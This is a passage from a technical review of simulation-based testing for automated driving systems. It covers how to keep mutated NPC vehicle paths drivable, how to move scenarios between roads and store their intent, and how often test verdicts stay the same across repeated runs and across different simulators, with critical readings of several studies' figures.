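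Testers can at least detect the mismatch by comparing each NPC vehicle's actual path in Drivora's recordings with its waypoints. If the two differ by more than 20 centimetres, testers could save the actual path as the scenario.

### Keeping mutated paths drivable

The easiest remedy is to check a path before running it. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) treats a path as infeasible if the vehicle would leave the drivable area or hit a stationary vehicle. It separately penalises very sharp turns and spinning on the spot. *Learning from Risk* (2025) instead combines realism, fit with the map and danger in one weighted sum. A very dangerous path may then score well even if it slightly exceeds what the vehicle can physically do, so a fixed limit is safer for motion the tyres can't produce.

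The check has to suit the vehicle. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) rejects mutations that bring two waypoints too close together. That rule would accept the one-metre shift in the lane change, since the waypoints stay about 5 metres apart. The maritime study also sets waypoints for the vessel under test, so testers want unexpected paths, whereas an unexpected path for an NPC vehicle is a defect in the test.

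Rejecting every unrealistic mutation can leave a search stuck near its starting point. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes shrinking the change instead of rejecting it, until speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits taken from recorded traffic. An acceleration limit of 4 m/s² would reduce the one-metre shift to half a metre.

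The search can also change the driver's control commands instead of the car's path. The same paper describes methods that do this and then compute the path with a bicycle model, a simple vehicle model with one front and one rear wheel. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the NPC vehicle closest to the ego vehicle a random steering angle and uses the CARLA simulator to compute the resulting movement. That simulated car can therefore drive the path, but the search has less control over where it leads.

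Physical checks on waypoints from recorded traffic need some tolerance, because small measurement errors look like violent movements. At ten positions per second, a 5-centimetre error in one position changes the calculated acceleration by 10 m/s². According to *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), a widely used set of recorded drives contains many infeasible movements, and a model trained on it reproduced them. The model broke the physical limits in 15.6% of its predicted steps, but 89.1% of its trajectories contained at least one such step and would have failed a strict filter. Testers should therefore smooth recorded paths before checking them.

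### Searching over manoeuvres and storing waypoints

A better remedy is to mutate the manoeuvre and generate the waypoints afterwards. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) built a tool of this kind, ViSTA, to test Apollo in SVL Simulator. SVL joins waypoints with straight lines, so movement is implausible unless the waypoints are close together. Placing many close waypoints by hand is tedious, so ViSTA's users specify only a few "key waypoints" and the program fills in the rest.

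Each key waypoint comes from a simple manoeuvre, and a more complex manoeuvre combines several of these. A cut-in like the one in the example could consist of three:

| Manoeuvre | Key waypoint, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|
| drive straight for 20 m | 20 m ahead |
| change lanes over 30 m | 30 m ahead, 3.5 m to the right |
| drive straight for 100 m | 100 m ahead |

The program then joins the key waypoints with fifth-degree polynomials. Such a curve has six coefficients, enough to match the position, speed and acceleration at both ends. For a sideways movement D that starts and ends smoothly, it is

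y = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵),

where s again runs from 0 to 1. The curve in the waypoint table starts with a sudden sideways acceleration of 2.3 m/s². The fifth-degree curve builds up from zero and peaks at 2.2 m/s², so a controller can follow it more easily. Piazzoni and colleagues deliberately loosened the limits on acceleration and jerk, because they also wanted to simulate bad drivers.

Users can enter any parameter as a probability distribution. The program draws values from it, computes the dense waypoints and saves them in a JSON file, so every run of that file uses the same waypoints. ViSTA draws its values at random, but a search algorithm could choose them instead. For example, it could mutate the duration from 3 to 2.6 seconds, regenerate the curve and check the acceleration, which rises to 3 m/s². The Drivora template would receive only the finished waypoints.

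Researchers already test lane-keeping systems in this way. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) builds each road from eight 25-metre segments between waypoints, but its search changes only four values: the number of turns, the average curvature, and the type and strength of a disturbance to the camera image. The disturbance types first had to be ranked by their effect, because otherwise a small step from one type to the next would have been meaningless. A search over manoeuvre types would have the same difficulty, since a cut-in, a U-turn and an emergency stop have no obvious order.

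A search that needs more freedom can use a few adjustable points. *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025) starts with a reference path, moves n points sideways from it, adjusts the speed at each and draws a smooth curve through them. With three points, the lane change would have six adjustable numbers, a sideways shift and a speed for each point, which is enough for the NPC vehicle to hesitate or swerve back. A one-metre shift would also spread over a longer stretch of road. If it built up and faded smoothly over three seconds, it would add about 2.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration instead of 8.

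These methods restrict the search to movements that the curve can produce. This limit is reasonable for most tests, but testing reactions to a skidding car, for example, would require a different model of movement.

### Moving a scenario to another road

ViSTA makes waypoints less dependent on one map by storing each key waypoint relative to the previous one. A user gives the vehicle a new starting position and direction, and the program calculates the remaining waypoints. This works on another straight road but not on a bend. On a bend with a 200-metre radius, a car that drives 50 metres straight ahead ends up more than 6 metres from the middle of its lane.

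Lane-relative (Frenet) coordinates describe a position by its distance along the lane and its sideways distance from the lane's centre line. To place a waypoint, the adapter measures the first distance along the new lane's centre line, then moves sideways at a right angle to it. If the sideways distance is expressed as a fraction of the lane width, "halfway into the next lane" keeps its meaning on a narrower road.

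In *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024), Blattner, Birchler and colleagues used Frenet coordinates to generate test roads. They report a substantial reduction in invalid tests across more than 1,174 simulated cases. Their results concern the shape of the road, so they don't show that traffic scenarios can be moved successfully from one road to another.

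Even with lane-relative coordinates, the new road has to be similar to the original. The example needs two lanes in the same direction for at least 170 metres without a junction. Bends also change the test because the inner lane is shorter. On a 60-degree left-hand bend, the difference is about 3.7 metres, so an NPC vehicle in the left lane gains that much on an ego vehicle driving at the same speed in the right lane. In a cut-in with a gap of 2.5 metres, this could turn a crash into a comfortable pass.

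The bend also uses some of the tyres' grip. At 10 m/s on a bend with a 50-metre radius, the car needs 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration just to stay in its lane, so the tester should repeat the acceleration check after the move. The simulator's map and the driving system's HD map must also both contain a suitable pair of lanes, and *SafePlanner* (2026) points out that the two maps can differ.

### Restoring the intent

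The `npc_vehicles` entry doesn't contain the term "cut-in", so to identify one a reviewer has to plot the waypoints on the right map, find the lanes and work out where the ego vehicle will be. The reviewer may still be unable to tell, because whether the waypoints produce a cut-in depends on the ego vehicle's speed.

Waypoints make it hard to measure what a set of tests covers, because a list of coordinates has no categories for scenarios. A folder of 500 scenario files may contain 500 slightly different cut-ins and no pedestrians stepping into the road. *SafePlanner* instead describes a scenario as a series of pairs, each combining a change of scene with an NPC behaviour, so testers can list the possible combinations and see which ones they haven't tried.

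Safety requirements also refer to situations rather than coordinates. The EU's time-to-collision threshold for cut-ins applies only when a vehicle is cutting in, so a tester has to know which scenario files contain cut-ins to use it.

Cheng and colleagues allow extra attributes in their template, so a method's adapter could save the intent alongside the waypoints. The field names and values below are illustrative:

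```json
"intent": {
  "manoeuvre": "cut-in",
  "actor": "npc_1",
  "from_lane": "left of ego",
  "to_lane": "ego lane",
  "parameters": {"gap_m": 20, "speed_mps": 10,
                 "start_s": 2, "duration_s": 3},
  "expected_ego_speed_mps": 12,
  "priority": "ego",
  "requirement": "REQ-017",
  "generator": "adapter 1.2, quintic curve",
  "parent": "cutin_0412"
}
```

With the parameters and the generator's version, another group can rebuild the waypoints for a different road. A tester could tell from the expected speed that an ego vehicle at 20 m/s will miss the conflict. The priority entry shows who has to give way, which matters when the tester decides whether a collision was the ADS's fault. The last entry identifies the scenario from which the search produced this one. An executor can run the file without using any of this metadata, so the metadata doesn't make the scenario depend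 on another group's software.

Labels can become wrong if a search changes the waypoints but keeps the old metadata. The adapter should therefore regenerate the metadata after each mutation, and the tester should check each label against the recorded run.

To find real examples of a logical scenario, Yan and colleagues check whether the positions, speeds and lane numbers in a traffic recording match the scenario's conditions within a short time around the critical event. The same check on a simulator's recording could add a second label for the manoeuvre that actually happened. A run with "cut-in" as its intended manoeuvre and "none" as its observed one would then not count towards the coverage of cut-ins.

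## Does the same scenario give the same verdict in another simulator?

Another group can tell from a label such as "cut-in" what a scenario tests, but not whether its own simulator will give the same result. Even the original simulator may give a different result when it runs the same file again.

### Ten runs in one simulator

Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times in CARLA with the same driving system. The results differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). When they ran 1,000 randomly generated scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, the results differed in only three.

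They call a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any safety requirement changes from run to run. A scenario is therefore flaky if the ego vehicle runs one red light in each of nine runs and two in the tenth, although an ordinary oracle would fail all ten runs. At most 43.6% of scenarios switch between pass and fail, and the share may be much lower.

One of the least stable scenarios is a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the NPC vehicle accelerates past the ego vehicle, cuts in and causes a severe collision, and the ego vehicle does not finish its route. In another, the NPC vehicle is still slightly behind when it changes lanes. They collide at a lower relative speed, and the ego vehicle recovers and reaches its destination. A collision oracle fails both runs, but an oracle that checks only whether the ego vehicle arrived would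 pass the second.

The figures for CARLA and MetaDrive don't show how much of the difference comes from the simulators. TransFuser++ can't run in MetaDrive, so the two experiments used different driving systems. MetaDrive's scenarios are also simpler.

Osikowicz and colleagues compared two runs of each scenario step by step to find where the differences begin. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations that the simulator sent to the driving system. The differences therefore start mostly when CARLA sets up the scenario. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them at the first or second observation.

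They measured how far two runs drift apart by multiplying the similarities of every observation and driving command. In CARLA, the average product fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Small differences can produce this drop, because 12 seconds contain 480 observations and commands, and an average similarity of 99.5% for each is enough to bring the product down to 10%. In MetaDrive, the average product was still 95.4% after two minutes.

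Several things can cause such differences. A simulator runs many tasks in parallel, and they may finish in a different order each time. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Some programs use the computer's clock where they should use simulated time. CARLA also relies on a game engine, whose developers may have prioritized fast graphics over exact repetition.

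Most of the variation was in two requirements, avoiding collisions with other vehicles and keeping up with traffic. Violations at red lights and stop signs hardly varied. Both unstable requirements depend on the surrounding cars, which CARLA's traffic manager controls in Bench2Drive. (CARLA 0.9.15 also has a known fault in its collision detection.) NPC vehicles on fixed waypoints might behave more consistently, but no one seems to have measured this in Drivora.

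Flaky tests make it harder to compare simulators. Suppose a scenario ends in a crash in half of all runs, in simulator A and simulator B alike. If a tester runs it once in each, the verdicts will differ half the time, although the simulators behave identically. In general, if the chance of a crash is p in both simulators, two single runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

Even if a scenario crashes in only one run in ten, two runs of it will give different verdicts 18% of the time. A tester therefore needs to compare failure rates rather than single verdicts. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a run.

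### One pedestrian in two industrial simulators

Researchers noticed some years ago that the same scenario can give different verdicts in different simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier test of PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The original test used PreScan, a commercial simulator from Siemens. They moved the search algorithm and PeVi to Pro-SiVIC, a competing product from the ESI Group.

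In the simple test scene, a car drives along a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. It looked for collisions or near misses in which PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian, which the study calls safety violations.

Borg and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each simulator and kept 400 scenarios from each. They then ran PreScan's scenarios in Pro-SiVIC and Pro-SiVIC's in PreScan:

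| Simulator used in the search | Safety violations there | Still violations in the other simulator | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The search method transferred well, finding about as many violations in the new simulator as in the old one. The verdicts transferred well only from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. A search in PreScan picks scenarios that are dangerous in PreScan, and two thirds of the violations it found disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. A single agreement rate for a pair of simulators can therefore be misleading, because it also depends on which simulator the scenarios came from.

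Of the 151 violations that disappeared, 45 were still collisions or near misses, but PeVi now detected the pedestrian. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough to count as a near miss. The smallest distance between them changed by at least 4 metres in 62 of PreScan's 400 scenarios. PeVi only warns the driver and never brakes, so these changes came from the way the two simulators move cars and pedestrians. A system that brakes could make the difference larger, because a late detection would also change the car's path.

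Some measurements were more consistent between simulators than others. The distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area changed by less than a metre in 88% of PreScan's scenarios. The time to collision was much less consistent, partly because PeVi records four seconds whenever its sensor misses the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator and choosing measures that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

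In both simulators, every scenario in which the car drove at 20 m/s or faster resulted in a safety violation. Developers could act on this general conclusion even though many of the individual tests behind it didn't transfer.

Moving the study to Pro-SiVIC took a lot of work, including a researcher's two-month visit to the original study's lead developer. The team removed buildings and shadows from the scene to make the two versions more alike, but some differences remained. PreScan's pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps hers like a sprinter. The new connection also lost about a fifth of the messages to PeVi, so the team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

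### Why did passes rise from 61% to 98%?

In *OpenCat*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2025) also tried moving tests between simulators, with far more tests but no traffic. They took 32,580 roads from SensoDat, a public collection of lane-keeping tests for BeamNG, and converted them from OpenDRIVE into Catmull-Rom splines. These are smooth curves through a list of control points, and the Udacity simulator can build roads from them.

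In BeamNG, the car stayed in its lane on 19,926 of the roads, or 61%. In Udacity, it did so on 32,035, or 98%. This large gap may not come from the simulators alone, because the driver changed too. SensoDat's results probably come from BeamNG's own autopilot, which is given the shape of the road in advance. In Udacity, Ali and colleagues used DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images.

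The experiment can't separate the two causes. A difference in speed alone could have a large effect, since a car that takes a bend twice as fast needs four times as much grip. Running DAVE-2 on the same roads in BeamNG would show how much of the gap comes from the simulator. This is possible because other researchers have already trained DAVE-2 to drive in both simulators.

The order of difficulty also changed. SensoDat groups its tests by the program that generated the roads. In BeamNG, the AmbieGen roads were the hardest, with pass rates of 51% to 58%. In Udacity, DAVE-2 passed at least 98% of the tests in every AmbieGen group, and its worst results, about 90%, came from two groups of Frenetic roads. A developer who kept only the roads that were difficult in BeamNG would therefore have dropped those that were difficult in Udacity.

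The computer may also have mattered. Ali and colleagues ran some groups on Windows and others on a Mac, and they describe the results as similar. But on the Frenetic roads, their counts add up to 273 failures in 4,677 tests on Windows (5.8%) and 69 in 7,458 on the Mac (0.9%). No group ran on both machines, so harder roads in the Windows groups could explain the difference. Because the difference is sixfold, the computer's effect is worth checking before attributing a failure to the simulator or the driver.

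Ali and colleagues report that the conversion was 100% accurate, which would rule it out as a cause. Their formula is

accuracy = (1 − average distance / diagonal) × 100%.

The average distance is between points on the new spline and points on the original road, and the diagonal is that of the smallest box around the original points. The result follows largely from the method, because a Catmull-Rom spline passes through its control points and OpenCat takes those points from the original road. OpenCat produces only one spline point per segment. If that point is the control point at the start of the segment, the distance is zero even if the curve fits badly between control points.

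If the control points are 20 metres apart on a bend with a 20-metre radius, the spline runs about half a metre inside the true bend midway between two of them. The formula would still give 100%, because it doesn't include any positions between the control points.

Dividing by the diagonal also makes errors look small. The largest road the Udacity tests accept fits in a 250-metre square, which has a diagonal of 354 metres. With an average error of 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane, the accuracy would still round to 100%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the conversion is good, although it may well be, and an example road in the paper does look right. A better check would compare many points between the control points and report the largest error in metres.

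### Counting only the failures that simulators share

If one simulator's verdict is unreliable, testers can run the scenario in several simulators and trust the failures they have in common. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such a group of simulators "digital siblings". They used BeamNG and Udacity, which compute a car's movement differently. BeamNG models the car as a body that can deform, while Udacity models it as a rigid body.

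They first had to make one driver work in every simulator, so they trained each neural network on equal numbers of images from each simulator and gave the roads the same colours and lane markings. A group that tests a finished commercial system usually can't retrain it this way.

A search then generated difficult roads separately in each simulator, and each simulator ran the other's roads too. Biagiola and colleagues grouped the roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators. If the car left the lane on four of five roads in BeamNG and one of five in Udacity, the combined score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it failed on four of five in both, the score is 0.64.

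The score is better for ranking than as a probability. If the failure rate is 80% in both simulators, the score is 64%, but the best estimate is surely closer to 80%. The score does still put shared failures at the top, as Biagiola and colleagues wanted.

To check it, they ran the same roads in a third simulator that closely models a real 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. The combined results predicted failures there better than either BeamNG or Udacity alone. This is encouraging, but the reference was still a simulator, and a model car is very different from a full-size car on a motorway.

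Searching separately in each simulator wastes time on failures that don't occur in the other. Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, therefore runs every new road in two simulators during the search. It gives each road one score per simulator for how far the car strays from the middle of its lane, and another for how much those scores differ. A road counts as a failure only if the car exceeds the limit of 2.2 metres in both simulators. If the car strays by 2.5 and 2.4 metres on one road and by 2.9 and 1.0 metres on another, only the first road counts as a failure, and it also scores better for agreement.

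Sorokin and colleagues then took a sample of the failures and ran each road five times in a simulator that the search hadn't used. They called a failure valid only if the car left its lane all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

The gap between 70% and 47% is partly a result of the study's design. Failures found in a single simulator had to recur in two new simulators, while MultiSim's had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. The comparison shows that a developer can trust MultiSim's reports more, but not that MultiSim finds more valid failures in total. With DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair because it reported more failures overall.

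The averages also conceal large differences between simulator pairs. With DAVE-2, 99% of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey (the model-car simulator) were valid, compared with only 55% for BeamNG and Udacity. With TCP, a network that also takes a planned path as input, the order reversed, with 80% valid for BeamNG and Udacity and about 26% for BeamNG and Donkey. A tester can't know in advance which pair will suit a new driving system, and choosing the wrong one lowers the share of valid failures by far more than the five-point difference between MultiSim and digital siblings.

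Sorokin and colleagues didn't try to establish why the simulators gave different verdicts, but they noticed that Udacity's car couldn't steer as sharply as the others, which may explain many of the failures that occurred only in that simulator. They also noticed that in BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes drifted into the left lane on a short stretch of road before a left turn. They suggest that scenario definitions should include the vehicle's characteristics. The Drivora template describes the vehicle only by its model name.

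"Valid" here means that a failure recurs in other simulators, which isn't quite the same as happening in reality. If one simulator models tyre grip accurately and two don't, a real failure in a sharp bend might appear only in the first, and MultiSim would discard it. MultiSim could also accept a failure that wouldn't happen in reality, since BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey could all share an unrealistic feature, such as a perfectly flat road.

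These experiments also contain no traffic, so differences in how simulators move NPC vehicles can't affect the results. Extending the experiments to Apollo or Autoware would be much harder. Sorokin and colleagues write that "no existing autonomous driving stack is truly simulator-agnostic".

### The same start but a different path

Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *MultiDrive*, studied how a difference between two simulators develops during a run. Their software runs the same scenario in CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional, and in BeamNG. The same motion planner, FrenetiX, drives the car in both.

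In CommonRoad, the car moves exactly as FrenetiX plans. In BeamNG, a controller turns the plan into steering and throttle, and the simulated car's response depends on its weight and tyres. MultiDrive then sends the car's actual position back to FrenetiX, which makes its next plan from there. A small error in one step therefore affects all the later plans.

After conversion, the starting positions and directions in BeamNG matched those in CommonRoad in all the tested scenarios, including 78 with a single vehicle. But the paths differed, and the sideways difference was largest in tight bends with a large turning angle. Kaufeld and colleagues also tried three kinds of car in BeamNG. The shape of the road affected the difference more than the choice of car did, though a small city car strayed the most.

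This experiment isolates the simulator's effect much better than OpenCat does, because the planner and the starting state stay the same. It also suggests that a lane-keeping verdict is more likely to change on a sharp bend, where a few extra centimetres may put a wheel over the line, than on a gentle one, where the two cars follow almost the same path.

MultiDrive can't start a car in BeamNG at speed, so every vehicle begins from a standstill. This matters for cut-ins because one at 30 m/s would need a long run-up, during which the cars' motion in the two simulators could already diverge. The missing initial speed in the Drivora template causes a similar problem.

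A run took 14 seconds on average in CommonRoad and 182 seconds in BeamNG, the more detailed simulator. Running most scenarios in CommonRoad and only the important ones in BeamNG would save time, but it is hard to know which ones are important before running them.

### Can a program predict when the simulators will agree?

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a scenario will give the same verdict in another simulator. They tested the method on two driving systems. For Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, they used CARLA as the detailed simulator and a simple program that needs less compute because it lacks realistic sensors and physics. For FrenetiX, they used MultiDrive to run scenarios in BeamNG and CommonRoad.

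They began by running 592 scenarios in both simulators and comparing the verdicts. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. (The paper is inconsistent about which system had the higher rate, and about whether the cheap or the detailed simulator missed more failures.)

These rates sound better than they are, because nearly all the agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten, failed in both simulators. The verdicts differed on 21.5% to 37.7% of scenarios, so of those that failed in at least one simulator, only about 4% to 7% failed in both.

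Two unrelated simulators could agree about as often. Suppose one fails 10% of scenarios and the other 18%, each at random. Both would fail only 1.8% of scenarios, yet they would agree on 76% of verdicts. These failure rates are invented, so the example doesn't prove that the real simulators had nothing in common. But a high agreement rate means little when most scenarios are easy. A tester should also check how many of one simulator's failures recur in the other.

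SimFusion can work even if the simulators don't agree often, as long as its classifier can predict when they will. For each new scenario in a search, the classifier estimates the probability of agreement from parameters such as the ego vehicle's speed and the distance to a pedestrian. If the estimate is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simulator that takes less compute. Otherwise, it runs in the more detailed one.

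Sorokin and colleagues compared this with three other searches. One used only the cheap simulator and one only the detailed simulator. The third used a surrogate model, which predicts a scenario's fitness scores and runs the detailed simulator only when the prediction is uncertain. They confirmed reported failures in the detailed simulator. These are the average numbers of confirmed failures over six runs:

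| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, and it used that simulator 31% less often. The advantage was smallest in the cut-in scenario, at about 1.4 times as many failures.

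To measure how much the classifier's predictions contributed, Sorokin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than this random version with Autoware Mini and 22% more with FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, the random version would therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the improvement seems to come from mixing the simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. It isn't obvious why mixing helps so much, since the less detailed simulator found almost no failures by itself.

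The prediction is also sometimes wrong. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the detailed one. Of these, 20% failed with the pedestrian crossing and 16% failed with FrenetiX. SimFusion is good for finding many failures quickly, but a pass in its simpler simulator is therefore poor evidence that the driving system is safe.

The classifier has to learn from scenarios that have already run in both simulators. Collecting these took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. A team that tests one system repeatedly can soon recover that time, but the classifier would probably need new training data for a different driving system or simulator.

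SimFusion treats the detailed simulator as correct. This is reasonable for saving time, but it doesn't show whether CARLA's failures would also occur in BeamNG. MultiSim would be better for someone who doubts both simulators.

### What a shared format can guarantee

All these methods need to run one scenario in several simulators, so a shared format would make them all easier. Such a format can guarantee that each simulator receives the same instructions, such as starting positions, waypoints, traffic light timing and the ego vehicle's destination. If the file also contains the oracle's formula and threshold, every simulator can apply the same rule for passing.

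A unified scenario definition can't guarantee that the cars respond in the same way in every simulator. Suppose two simulators run the same file with the same ADS. In both, the ego vehicle is 2 metres behind an NPC vehicle that has just cut in, and is closing at 5 m/s when the ADS commands full braking. If the first simulator's tyres allow a deceleration of 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 1.6 metres and the ADS passes. If the second's allow only 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 2.1 metres to avoid the NPC vehicle, so the cars collide.

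If the gap were 10 metres, the ADS would pass in both simulators. But a search moves towards the 2-metre case, because there the ADS only just passes or fails. In MultiSim's results, a classifier predicted most disagreement for roads between the failing and passing ones. Scenarios from a search are therefore among the least likely to keep their verdict in another simulator. A tester who wants a failure to transfer can also run slightly easier versions of it, for example with gaps of 2.5 and 3 metres. If the ADS still crashes, a small change in tyre grip is less likely to reverse the result.

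Groups that share scenarios should also report failure counts, the versions of the simulator and driving system, the time step and the computer used. "Eight crashes in ten runs" is much more useful than "fail". If another simulator produces two crashes in ten runs, the difference is probably real, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. A difference of six crashes to three could easily be chance, and the group would need more runs to find out.

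When the difference is real, the tester can trace it as Osikowicz and colleagues did, by finding the first step at which the two recordings diverge. If the NPC vehicle leaves its planned path first, the executor or the simulator's vehicle model is the likely cause. If the NPC vehicle moves identically but the ADS gives a different command, the sensor data probably differs. If the commands match and only the ego vehicle's movement differs, the tester should compare brakes, tyres and steering. The recordings will always differ somewhat, so the tester needs to choose a tolerance, such as 10 centimetres, and repeat each run in the same simulator to see how much it varies.
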